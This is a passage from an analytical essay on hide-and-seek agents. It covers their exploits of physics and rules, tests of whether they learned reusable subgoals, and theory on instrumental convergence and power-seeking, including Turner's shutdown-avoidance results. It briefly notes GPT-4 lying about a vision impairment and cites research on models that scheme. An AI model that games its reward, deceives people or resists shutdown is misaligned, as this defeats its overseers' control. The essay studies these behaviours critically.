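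Replacing MuJoCo with a flawless physics engine and changing nothing else would stop ramps from passing through walls, but seekers would still surf, because the rules let agents push while off the floor. Keeping MuJoCo but letting agents push only while touching the floor would stop surfing, but ramps would still leave through the corner. Baker and colleagues' list of the design flaws that agents exploited also has separate entries for surfing, running away behind boxes and inaccuracies in the physics simulation.

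The accounts probably differ because "physics" can mean either the engine or the rules designers build on top of it. To someone watching the video, a seeker gliding across the floor on a box breaks the laws of mechanics either way. Dharna and colleagues add to the confusion by quoting OpenAI's explanation with "in MuJoCo" inserted after "actuation mechanism", which moves the flaw from the game to the engine. MuJoCo applies the force, but only because the designers' model of an agent specifies it.

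The designers wanted agents that moved over the ground and counted surfing as unwanted, although one could also argue that it was an overlooked legal move, since they wrote the move action themselves. The trap in the corner used rules that worked as the designers wanted.

The classification helps show which exploits the designers could have foreseen. They could in principle have discovered box surfing on paper, by asking when the move action should not work. But reading the rules would never have revealed that a ramp can pass through a corner, which somebody had to discover by pushing ramps into corners.

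Ramp launching is harder to classify as a legal move or a simulator exploit. It may have been legal, since a skier who takes a ramp at speed also leaves the ground. If the seekers rose higher than their speed and the force of the move action can explain, the launch relied on an error in the physics engine.

### Twenty-six stories out of how many?

Dharna and colleagues conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. OpenAI likewise writes that agents exploit their environments "quite often". These judgements deserve some weight because they come from people who have trained many agents, but a collection of stories can't show how common exploits are, because nobody counted the projects in which agents did roughly what their designers expected. Twenty-six cases could come from 100 projects, a rate of 26%, or from 100,000, a rate of 0.026%.

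The stories are not a random sample either. The organisers publicly asked for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, especially through behaviour that could seem unsafe, and wrote in the call that such stories teach "how the unexpected is routine". They also approached researchers who had already told them such stories informally. Researchers whose agents had behaved as planned had nothing to submit.

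Most contributors were also describing work they had finished, when they already knew which behaviour had turned out to be interesting. In most of these cases, the only record of what they had expected is their memory.

The collection does have better safeguards than ordinary hearsay. Sixteen of the 26 accounts are new, it marks the researchers' own words as quotations, and it gives a source for every story. It also corrects an exaggerated story about the language model GPT-4 hiring a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. Researchers had suggested hiring someone and had supplied the account for doing so, but press reports in 2023 described the model as acting spontaneously. The model did make up the lie that it had a vision impairment.

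*Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025), criticises research into whether language models scheme, meaning that they covertly pursue goals their developers don't share. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes, which relied on stories like the ones above. The chimpanzee Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Her trainers wrote down the most impressive signs without asking how often an apt combination would come up by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it, and funding for the field collapsed.

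Summerfield's group want researchers to rely less on anecdotes, include control conditions and avoid unwarranted talk of mental states. Chance is less of a concern with trained agents than with apes, because a researcher can run the same policy thousands of times, close the suspected loophole and see whether the score falls. Box surfing appeared in several differently configured versions of hide-and-seek, and the hiders learned a defence against it, so it did not arise by chance. The evidence for ramp removal and ramp launching is much weaker, because OpenAI published no counts for them.

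Baker's group indirectly shaped part of the published sequence of strategies by choosing which exploits to remove. They never prompted the seekers to get onto a box, but they prevented endless running and left box surfing in place.

Defenders of case reports reply that one case is enough to show that something is possible. They are right, provided the case is real and correctly explained. Box surfing, for example, refutes any claim that the designers of a carefully built game know everything it allows, however rare such exploits are. Baker and colleagues claim only this much when they call their results a proof of concept. Summerfield's group draw a related distinction between capability, what a system is able to do, and propensity, what it tends to do. A single sound case can establish capability, but establishing propensity requires counts and controls. Summerfield's group don't dispute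 that exploits happen, and they cite a large literature on systems that exploit badly specified goals.

Some exploits have appeared in more than one experiment. In 2019, 25 years after Sims's falling creatures, reinforcement learning in a two-dimensional simulator produced closely related body shapes. An evolutionary algorithm made a six-legged robot travel on its back without using its feet, and a later reinforcement learning experiment produced a humanoid that slid along on its hips. These repeats don't show how often exploits occur, but they make particular exploits easier to foresee. Researchers who score simulated bodies by speed can expect some to develop long legs and fall over, as Sims's creatures did.

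## Tests of whether the agents learned reusable subgoals

A closed fort is a subgoal in the loose sense used so far, because the hiders build it and it leads to reward. They may have learned it in a form that would work in other games, something like "get behind a closed barrier", or they may have learned habits that produce forts in hide-and-seek and nothing useful elsewhere. If they learned the reusable form, a designer should expect the same agents to take shelter in a new game, but otherwise their forts are a poor guide to how they will behave there.

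### Habit or subgoal

The keeper in the storeroom slides the bolt on the first step of every episode. It may have learned to bring about a bolted door, or it may have learned only to make that movement at that moment. Both kinds of keeper act alike in the ordinary storeroom, so a researcher has to change something to tell them apart:

- *A new task.* Put the keeper in a room where the only way to block the door is with a heavy shelf. A keeper that has learned to shut thieves out should use the shelf, or at least learn to do so faster than a beginner.
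- *A means that stops working.* Break the bolt so that it no longer holds the door. A keeper with only the habit goes on sliding it and loses a coin each time.
- *A cause inside the network.* Find a pattern of activity that stands for the bolted door, change the pattern, and see whether the keeper's behaviour changes to match.

Each test can give a misleading result. A keeper may fail in the new room only because it has never encountered a shelf. The second test counts only if training included no broken bolts, because otherwise the keeper may have learned a separate habit for each kind of bolt. The third test requires changing the pattern as well as finding it, because a network can hold information that doesn't affect its actions.

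### Five new tasks for hide-and-seek agents

Baker and colleagues gave agents trained in hide-and-seek five new tasks, which use the same actions and kinds of object but involve only one agent. They compared these agents with others that had trained on rewards for novelty and others that started with random weights.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Result of training in hide-and-seek first |
|---|---|---|
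| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Shelter construction | Enclose a fixed cylinder with boxes | Same final reward as starting from random weights, but slightly slower |
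| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than training on novelty |

Shelter construction is the test most similar to what hiders do. The program sends 100 rays from the walls of the room towards a cylinder, and the agent loses 0.001 reward at each step for every ray that reaches it, so the agent does best by enclosing the cylinder on all sides. Agents that had learned to build forts learned this task slightly more slowly than agents that had never moved a box.

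The researchers also repeated the tests with policies saved at each of the six stages of the main experiment. On lock and return, the score rose with every stage, and the last policy did 20% better than the first. On the two building tasks, the stage made little difference. The policy from the first stage, when agents only ran and chased, did about as well as the policies that had learned to build forts and lock ramps. The hide-and-seek agents seem to have learned most of what helped them with the blueprints before they built anything.

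For object counting, unlike the other four tests, the researchers froze the policy and trained only a small classifier to predict the count from the policy's memory, so the test measures what the memory already holds. The first-stage policy did extremely well, much better than any other, and performance then declined as the agents trained further. Perhaps hiders need to keep track of things behind walls when they run away, but not once they are in a closed fort.

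The group also tested trained hiders in larger versions of hide-and-seek without retraining them. With three or four ramps in the arena instead of two, the hiders' reward fell only gradually, which suggests that their defence doesn't depend on having exactly two ramps. But hiders that had only learned a habit of locking every ramp in sight would do as well on this test as hiders with a subgoal of leaving no ramp loose.

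### Entangled skills and other explanations

Baker's group think the agents' skills are *entangled*, meaning that the network has no separate skill of enclosing something that further training could apply to a cylinder. They conjecture that hide-and-seek training helped on three tasks because the agents could reuse features, such as an encoding of where the boxes are. The other two tasks would have required reusing skills, which is harder. If this is right, fort building is closer to a habit than to a reusable subgoal. The results by stage fit this explanation, since a policy that has only run and chased may already have useful features but can't have building skills.

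The tests may also have hidden a skill the agents had. Before each task, the researchers reset the network's final dense layer to random weights, so the agent had to relearn part of how to turn the network's computations into actions. They also set the input for the time left in the preparation phase to zero, because the new tasks have no such phase. In hide-and-seek, a zero means that the seekers are free to move and the time for safe building is over. A policy that builds mainly during the preparation phase may therefore have started the shelter task as if the time for building had passed.

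Earlier experience with boxes seems to matter for shelter construction. When Baker's group compared several types of novelty-trained agents, those that had learned to handle boxes better did better on this task. This is evidence against another explanation, that shelter construction may be so easy to learn from scratch that earlier skill makes no difference, since the reward improves with every ray that a box blocks and so gives even a beginner useful feedback.

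The later policies did no worse than the earlier ones on the building tasks, which suggests that long training had not made the networks less able to learn new things.

The first two explanations are both still possible. A researcher could distinguish between them by keeping the final layer, leaving the clock running and checking whether a hider encloses the cylinder without retraining.

The paper doesn't test whether hiders stop using a strategy once it becomes useless. One such test would start them in a room that is already sealed. If they still dragged boxes to the door, they would be following a habit, whereas leaving the boxes alone would at least show that they respond to whether the shelter is complete.

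### Wrestlers in the wind

Two years before hide-and-seek, OpenAI researchers tried a simpler transfer test. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated bodies to play a version of sumo, in which an agent wins by knocking its opponent over or pushing it out of the ring. They then removed the opponent, set the inputs describing it to zero, and exposed the agent to a wind that it had never experienced. For comparison, they used an agent that had learned to walk on its own. The table shows how many steps each agent lasted on average before it fell or left the ring, out of a maximum of 500:

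| Force of the wind | Sumo agent | Walking agent |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 372 | 179 |
| 400 | 247 | 116 |
| 600 | 123 | 95 |

The sumo agent needed no further training, so this is a more direct transfer than any of the five tasks above. However, an agent trained to walk alone gets no practice at being shoved. Comparing the sumo agent with one trained alone under random pushes would show whether competition itself helped.

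The agents also did not discover entirely on their own that staying upright helps them win. During roughly the first 10–15% of training, the researchers rewarded them for standing, because agents that can't stand almost never win by accident. After that, standing helped only because an agent that fell lost the match. The skill that transferred may be a reflex of leaning against any push, which is useful in many settings but doesn't require an agent to represent "being upright" as a goal.

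The agents' tactics transferred less well than their balance. Bansal and colleagues found that policies trained for a very long time became good against particular types of opponent but did not generalize to others, such as those from a separate training run. In a penalty shoot-out game, kickers that always trained with the ball in the same place learned a kick that depended on that position. Both behaviors look like habits. Training against a pool of three policies made the two-legged wrestlers more robust but made little difference to the four-legged ones.

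### What capture-the-flag agents represent

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to play capture the flag in teams and examined the agents' networks. The maps changed with every game. A player scores by carrying the other team's flag back to its own base while its own team's flag is there.

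The researchers wrote 200 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether the agent's teammate has the flag and whether the agent will soon be in the opponents' base. For each question they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from the network's internal activity. The probe for whether both flags were lying loose away from their bases scored 91%, where guessing would score 50%. The score was 70% for an agent trained by plain self-play.

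One neuron was active only when the agent's teammate was holding the flag, although nobody had trained the agents to represent such facts. After 45,000 games, information about whether the teammate had the flag was spread across many neurons, and by about 200,000 games a single neuron carried it.

A teammate with the flag is an intermediate state on the way to winning, so this comes close to a represented subgoal. But the network may represent it only as a fact about the current situation, like being in a corridor, rather than as something to bring about. Jaderberg and colleagues report only what they could read from the network, and to find out they would have had to change the neuron's activity and watch what the agent did.

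In this project, agents were also rewarded for some of the means to winning. Winning was too rare a signal to learn from, so each agent had its own internal rewards and penalties for 13 game events, including picking up a flag and tagging an opponent. An evolutionary process adjusted the sizes of these rewards and penalties by replacing weak agents with altered copies of stronger ones. Early in training, the agents had a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the other team score both doubled. The process thus identified which intermediate events were worth rewarding at each stage, but only from a list the designers had written.

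Agents also learned tactics that were not on the list. They learned to wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear and to follow a teammate that was carrying a flag, though they mostly stopped following later in training. This shows that training can replace a tactic, but not that a finished agent would give one up when it stops working.

On a single fixed map, two professional game testers learned to beat a pair of fully trained agents consistently after six hours of practice. They studied the agents' preferred routes, drew maps and carried the flag along other paths. The agents seem to have kept to their routes even after those routes stopped working, which suggests that they are better described as habits than as subgoals. On maps that changed with every game, the testers won only 25% of the time.

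### Unseen games in XLand

Training on only one game does little to make an agent learn subgoals it could reuse in other games. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) instead trained agents on a huge variety of games in DeepMind's XLand, using a program to generate the games and their three-dimensional worlds. Each agent received its current goal as an input, such as being near a purple pyramid, and earned reward for every step in which the goal was met.

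The final agent could play hide-and-seek, a game held out of its training. As a seeker, it followed the hider closely. As a hider, it ran away and often went up a ramp to put a platform between itself and the seeker. Training included games in which an agent had to see another player who was pursuing a different goal, which weakens the evidence for transfer. The hiding that the researchers describe also consists of running and using the terrain, with no building.

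In a more direct test of tool use, the agent started below a platform with a purple pyramid on top and no ramp. It had never encountered such a world in training. The agent first moved around as if looking for a ramp, then began throwing objects about. After about five seconds, a slab landed with one end resting on the platform. The agent used a gadget to freeze the slab in place. Its prediction of future reward then rose sharply, and it climbed the slab to the pyramid.

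Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may have thrown the slab out of a general habit of disturbing its surroundings when it doesn't know what to do. If it threw the slab in order to make a ramp, that would be a good example of a subgoal carried into a new task. The freezing and climbing are stronger evidence of a reused subgoal, since the agent used the ramp as soon as there was one. But this is one episode that the researchers chose to describe, and the agent failed in related tests. It never reached the goal when it needed several ramps to climb several floors, and when it had to bridge a chasm, it fell in and got stuck, perhaps because it could get out of every pit in training.

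XLand also provides the clearest test of whether an agent drops a behaviour. In 500 simple tasks, the researchers changed the agent's goal partway through an episode, which had never happened during training. The agent did almost exactly as well on the new goal as when they also wiped its memory at the moment of the change, so its earlier pursuit didn't get in the way. However, the agent received the new goal as an input, so the test shows that it abandons its old behaviour when given a different goal, but not that it notices when a means has stopped serving the goal it still has.

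Further training helped far more than it had in hide-and-seek. The researchers gave the XLand agent another 100 million steps, about half an hour, on a set of hand-designed tasks. The highest conceivable score is 900, since an episode lasts 900 steps:

| Agent | Average share of the highest conceivable score |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch for 100 million steps | 9% |
| XLand agent without further training | 39% |
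| XLand agent with 100 million further steps | 77% |

The variety of games in XLand probably explains part of the difference from Baker's results. An agent that needs to fetch objects for hundreds of purposes can't tie fetching to any one of them. But the comparison also favoured XLand, because the new tasks used the same goal format as the training games, and half an hour was too short for most agents to learn anything from scratch.

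The researchers also found signs of goals in the network's activity. They could tell from it whether the agent's goal was currently met, although the agent never received its reward as an input. They could also tell whether the conditions held for the option the agent was pursuing, but not for the options it was ignoring. This is consistent with an agent that tracks a particular target. However, part of the network is designed to predict such conditions, and the researchers again only read the activity without changing it.

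### Changing a plan inside the network

The sumo, capture-the-flag and XLand agents are now mostly of historical interest. Researchers have since begun to alter what they find inside trained networks. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

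The agent is *model-free*, meaning its designers gave it no explicit model of the game for trying out moves in advance. It learned by ordinary reinforcement learning over 250 million steps. Bush and colleagues define planning as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and letting them influence actions.

For every square of the grid, the researchers trained probes to predict two things from the network's activity: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Because a probe might work out the likely moves from the position alone, the researchers compared these probes with others that were given only the board. The probes that used the network's activity did far better.

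Together, the predictions form routes from boxes to targets. While the agent was computing its next move, some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before it began, the predictions of its later moves became more accurate, as one would expect if it were using the time to improve its plan.

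They then changed the plans. A probe gives each possible answer $k$ for a square a score $w_k^\top g$, where $g$ is the network's activity for that square and $w_k$ is a list of weights. Adding $w_k$ to the activity raises the score of that answer:

$$g' = g + w_k, \qquad w_k^\top g' = w_k^\top g + \lVert w_k \rVert^2$$

In one set of 200 levels, the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and it normally took the short one. The researchers shifted the activity for squares on the short path towards "never", and for the first square of the long path towards the direction that led onto it. In a second set, they did the same with a short and a long route for a box. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent still solved the level, by the longer way. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size:

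| Layer of the network | Agent takes long path | With random vectors | Box takes long route | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors also diverted the agent in about 30% of the path levels, so disturbing the network is sometimes enough to change the agent's route. The evidence is therefore the difference between the two columns. The researchers also marked only the start of the longer path, and the agent completed the rest on its own. This is more likely if the network formed a new plan around the change than if it had a separate reflex for each square.

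Of these experiments, this one best supports calling the agent's intermediate steps subgoals. Pushing a box to a square halfway along its route is only a means of getting it to a target. The network represents that push in advance, and changing the representation changes the route. The researchers also give examples of the agent changing its plans when walls appear or disappear, which is relevant to whether it abandons a means that no longer works. The experiment doesn't show the agent reusing subgoals in a different game.

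Planning is also easier to detect in Sokoban because the game has one player, who sees the whole board, and nothing happens by chance. This network's memory has a separate cell for each square, so the researchers knew where to look. They report similar evidence from a simple version of Pac-Man and from a different type of network in Sokoban, but leave open whether ordinary agents learn to plan in ordinary environments. They also cite Jenner and others (2024), who found signs of looking ahead in a chess-playing network.

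Newer agents built on language models, such as those in *AgentGarten*, write down lessons between games. This may make their subgoals easier to read, but a researcher would still have to change a lesson and see whether the agent's behaviour changed.

A similar experiment is possible in hide-and-seek. A researcher could train a probe on a hider's memory at step 30 to predict which gap the hider will have filled with a box by step 96, and check that it does better than a probe given only the hider's observations. The researcher could then shift the memory towards a different gap and see whether the hider takes the box there. This would be harder than in Sokoban, because the memory has no cell for each place and up to three hiders build together, each with its own memory. Baker and colleagues report no such experiment, so their results support calling the fort a subgoal only in the loose sense.

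## What theory predicts about instrumental goals

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that certain means are useful for almost every goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in 2012, as the *instrumental convergence thesis*. He argued that achieving some intermediate goals would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and he predicted that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue those intermediate goals.

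The usual candidates for *convergent instrumental goals* are staying in operation, preventing changes to one's own goals, acquiring resources and information, and keeping one's options open. A robot can't fetch coffee once somebody has switched it off, so whatever its task, it has some reason to stay on. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, groups most of these under the heading of power. The instrumental convergence thesis matters to people who worry about advanced AI because it implies that a system could resist shutdown, or compete with people for resources, even if nobody gave it a goal that includes either.

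### One end state or three

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to a single end state, and the right path leads to a junction from which the agent can reach any of three others. The agent stays permanently in the end state it reaches, and only the reward there counts. If the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to have the highest one. The best end state is therefore on the right with probability 3/4, so an agent that always takes the best route will usually go right, even though reaching the junction has no value in itself.

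In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove a more general result that doesn't require independent draws. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The largest reward is on the left in 6 of these and on the right in 18. The group call the set of all such rearrangements the *orbit* of a reward function.

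Their theorem requires the larger set of end states to contain a copy of the smaller one, meaning that relabelling the states would turn the smaller set into part of the larger. The two sets must also be suitably separate. Then, for every reward function, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) strengthens this result by showing that if the larger set contains $n$ copies of the smaller, at least $n$ times as many rearrangements favour the larger set. At the fork, $n$ is 3, which matches the count of 18 to 6.

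Turner and colleagues define the power of a state $s$ as the agent's average ability to do well from there, taken over many possible reward functions $R$:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the return of the best policy for $R$, starting from $s$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent cannot control its starting state, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as the discount rate $\gamma$ approaches 1. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ close to 1, the left end state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. This average reward equals the probability above only because the rewards are uniformly distributed.

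A state with more power isn't always on the best route. In one of the group's examples, a path to the north can reach three end states, while another path can reach only two of them. The northern path leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3) but is the better choice for only a third of the rewards.

The results about end states also depend on the discount rate, $\gamma$. They assume an agent that maximizes its average reward over the long run. If $\gamma$ is 0, the agent considers only the reward one step ahead, so later states don't affect its choice.

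The theorem's best-known application is to shutdown. Models of a task often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, whereas an agent that keeps running can reach many other end states. For most rewards, the best policy therefore avoids shutdown. In the group's Pac-Man example, the rules of the game stay the same but other rewards replace the usual score, and most of those rewards still favour staying alive.

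### Where hide-and-seek departs from the theorem

The theorem compares many possible rewards, but each hide-and-seek team has one, which the designers wrote. Once the rewards at the fork are known, the probability that the best end state lies on the right changes from 3/4 to either 0 or 1. Turner and colleagues point out that their results also hold for individual reward functions, but only in the sense that most rearrangements of a given reward favour the larger set. The reward the designers chose might be one of the exceptions. The group acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards and don't pick them at random.

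The two teams' rewards in hide-and-seek are rearrangements of each other, because swapping the 1 and the −1 turns the hiders' reward into the seekers'. Both teams learned to control the ramps, the seekers to climb them and the hiders to put them out of reach. This is the smallest possible case of instrumental convergence, in which the same means serves two opposite goals. However, the hiders had no use for the ramps until the seekers did, so the two cases aren't independent.

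The theorem also assumes a single agent in a fixed environment, while a game of hide-and-seek has between two and six learners. A designer can treat the seekers' current policy as part of the environment and ask what would be best for the hiders, but the answer goes out of date as the seekers learn. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand when an agent that seeks power takes it away from others.

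In hide-and-seek, the hiders mostly learned to take power away from the seekers. A hider that shuts itself in a fort gives up nearly all the places it could have gone, which is hard to describe as keeping its options open. The fort is useful because it limits what the seekers can do. Locking a ramp fits the theory better, since the hiders can unlock it again and lose only time.

According to Tarsney, one agent's power comes at least partly at another's expense when the agents want different things and won't give way. Hide-and-seek is an extreme case, because each team gains exactly what the other loses. But if several friends order a pizza and each would accept anyone's choice of toppings, each of them has complete power over the order.

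The theorem also assumes a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and a policy that is already optimal. Hide-and-seek agents move through continuous space, can't see behind obstacles and aren't known to play optimally. Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that the policy is optimal and ask whether a training process is *retargetable*, which roughly means that changing the reward can redirect the agent from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. They show that a wide range of decision rules are retargetable, including some that choose by trial and error.

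The main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure and rewards are rare. The player starts with five possible moves, one of which is climbing down. Suppose an agent tries each move, learns its reward and then picks the best. At least four times as many rearrangements of the rewards lead it to pick one of the other four moves as lead it to climb down. A similar argument applies to leaving the first room, since far more screens are possible outside it than inside.

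But the second argument depends on how well the agent explores. DQN, an early algorithm, explores too poorly to get out of the first room, so no reward of the kind Turner and Tadepalli consider leads it to leave. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, probably can be redirected by changing its reward. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods are also more retargetable.

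This matches what happened in hide-and-seek. With small batches, the agents never learned to defend against ramps, and when the food was spread over a large enough square, the hiders ignored it and built a small fort. The theory can predict what a capable learner would tend to do, but not whether a particular training run will produce one.

### Following the arrows to the reward

A *causal influence diagram* shows which parts of the world an agent might benefit from controlling, given a known reward. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) developed the method in *Agent Incentives* to predict the behaviour of machine learning systems. The diagram has a node for the agent's decision, its reward and every other relevant variable. An arrow means that one variable directly affects another. Arrows into the decision show what the agent can observe when it decides.

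The group say that an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable $X$ if the effect of its decision on $X$, taken by itself, makes a difference to its reward. Formally, under every optimal policy,

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}[U \mid o]$$

for some alternative decision $d$. Here $o$ is what the agent observes and $U$ is its total reward. $U_{X_d}$ is the total reward if the agent acts as before but $X$ takes the value it would have had under $d$.

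In the storeroom, at $\gamma = 0.9$, the keeper gets its highest return, 5.51, by sliding the bolt. Suppose the keeper still spends the first step on the bolt, but the door ends up open, as it would have if the keeper had taken the coin instead. The thief then arrives at the fourth step, and the keeper gets only the second and third coins, for a return of $0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71$. Because the return changes, the keeper has an instrumental control incentive on the door.

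At $\gamma = 0.5$ the keeper does best to take the first coin and leave the door open, for a return of 1.75. If the door were also bolted without the keeper having to act, the return would rise to about 2.00. The incentive therefore exists here too, but the keeper never slides the bolt because it would lose more return by doing so than it would gain. The definition identifies variables that would be useful to control, without accounting for what the agent gives up to control them.

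Designers can often rule out an instrumental control incentive from the diagram alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on $X$ exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through $X$ to the reward. If there is such a path, whether the incentive exists depends on how strong the effects are.

One example is a program that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the program may gain by changing the user's opinions. The designers can remove this incentive by basing the reward on the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The program still has a reason to find posts the user would like.

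### A diagram of hide-and-seek

The method handles a single decision. To apply it to hide-and-seek, one can treat the choice of the hiders' whole policy as that decision and the seekers' current policy as a fixed part of the world. The main paths are then:

- hiders' policy → hiders' positions → line of sight → reward
- hiders' policy → positions of the boxes → line of sight → reward
- hiders' policy → positions of the ramps → where the seekers can go → line of sight → reward

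Anyone who has read the rules could draw this diagram before training. It identifies both boxes and ramps as possible instrumental goals, even though no arrow leads directly from either to the reward.

This prediction is correct but vague. The same diagram applies to hiders that build forts and to hiders that carry boxes around as shields, as some did in the versions without walls. The diagram can show that a means might become worth using, but not when. While the seekers only chased the hiders, moving a ramp had no effect on where the seekers went, so the hiders had no incentive to move one. The incentive appeared once the seekers had learned to climb.

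Box surfing is a harder test because the seekers' diagram allows for it without specifically predicting it. The diagram has a path from the seekers' policy through the boxes to the line of sight, because seekers can push loose boxes around. It would have the same path if the seekers had only ever pushed boxes out of their way.

To identify surfing, the designer would need a separate node for how far a box travels while a seeker stands on it. The path would run from the seekers' policy to this distance, then to the seeker's position above the fort, the line of sight and the reward. The first arrow exists only because the move action also works when a seeker is off the ground. A designer who assumed that a rider can't move its own box would leave that arrow out, and the method would then show no incentive. The diagram therefore misses surfing, unless it is too coarse to distinguish surfing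 from pushing a box.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires known causal relationships. They consider this less of a problem when designing incentives, because the relationships often follow from the designers' own choices. Box surfing is a counterexample, because OpenAI's team chose the movement rule and still didn't foresee what it allowed.

The group also say that their diagrams can't easily represent causal relationships that change over time. These relationships change constantly in hide-and-seek. When a hider locks a box, for example, the seekers' policy no longer affects where that box is.

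The method might have been more useful in the food game where the hiders trapped the seekers in a corner. A diagram of that game has a path from the hiders' policy through the seekers' positions to the food and the reward. The fort the designers expected and the trap the hiders used instead both follow this path, so the diagram doesn't show which one the hiders would learn. But it would have given the designers a reason to ask how the hiders could control the seekers' positions, for example by pushing them.

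Researchers have since extended these diagrams to several decision-makers, so the seekers' policy would no longer have to be held fixed. Ward and others (2024) extended them to intention. Everitt and colleagues describe an earlier account of intention that is narrower than a control incentive, because it includes only the variables that determine what the best policy does. That would presumably exclude the storeroom door at $\gamma = 0.5$, where control would be useful but the keeper does nothing to get it. With either extension, the diagram would still lack any arrow that the designer doesn't know about.

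### How strong a thesis?

Writers on AI risk have used hide-and-seek as evidence for instrumental convergence. Hendrycks and others (2023) cite it as a case in which agents have already learned instrumental goals. Ngo and others include acquiring tools among the subgoals that many aims share. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) describes a future in which large networks, trained together on many tasks, come to value survival, resources and coalitions because these led to reward in training. He offers this as an illustration and calls it implausibly specific.

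The scenario requires agents to adopt their former means as goals and keep pursuing them in new settings, which hide-and-seek has not shown. When Baker and colleagues gave trained hiders a new task that called for a shelter, the hiders' experience of building forts gave them no advantage.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people often defend a weak version of the thesis and then draw conclusions that need a much stronger one. He separates three:

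| Version | What it claims |
|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Some means would help to achieve a wide range of goals |
| Goal Pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue such means |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | They would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity |

The second version doesn't always follow from the first, because agents may care about several things. More money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The third version adds a claim about degree. Most people want some money, but very few want to rule the world.

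He then argues that Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish the third version. One of his objections is that the theorem supports a different conclusion, that agents will tend to avoid shutdown and preserve their options. Showing that they would also disempower humanity takes further argument. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who suggests that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

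Another objection is that the result depends on how states are counted. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. At the fork, replacing the one end state on the left with nine would reduce the probability that the best state lies on the right from 3/4 to 3/12, or 1/4. If the theorem's defenders accept this result, designers have an easy way to make shutdown attractive. If they reply that a sensible agent would see the nine states as much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will prefer.

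The second reply seems more plausible, and it weakens the argument from counting. A defender could say that the states outside Dreamland differ in ways that matter to most goals, while those inside don't. That may well be true, but it is an assumption about which goals agents are likely to have, and the theorem doesn't provide it. Hide-and-seek has the same problem, because the number of end states in its arena depends on how finely one divides the floor.

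Thorstad also objects that we learn little about a particular agent by rearranging its rewards. An agent acts on the values it has. Even if most rearrangements of those values would lead to harm, that doesn't show the agent could easily have had harmful values. How easily it could have had them depends on how it learned its values, which the model leaves out.

Elsewhere in the paper, he relies on weaker evidence. To show that modern systems are unlikely to pursue a badly stated goal regardless of the harm, he asks the language model GPT-4o whether it would give people tumours to cure cancer faster, and it answers no. That answer is limited evidence of how an agent built on the model will behave after more training. But he fairly observes that many examples of badly generalized goals come from very simple systems, and this applies to hide-and-seek, whose agents had very small networks.

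### What can be predicted without knowing the goal

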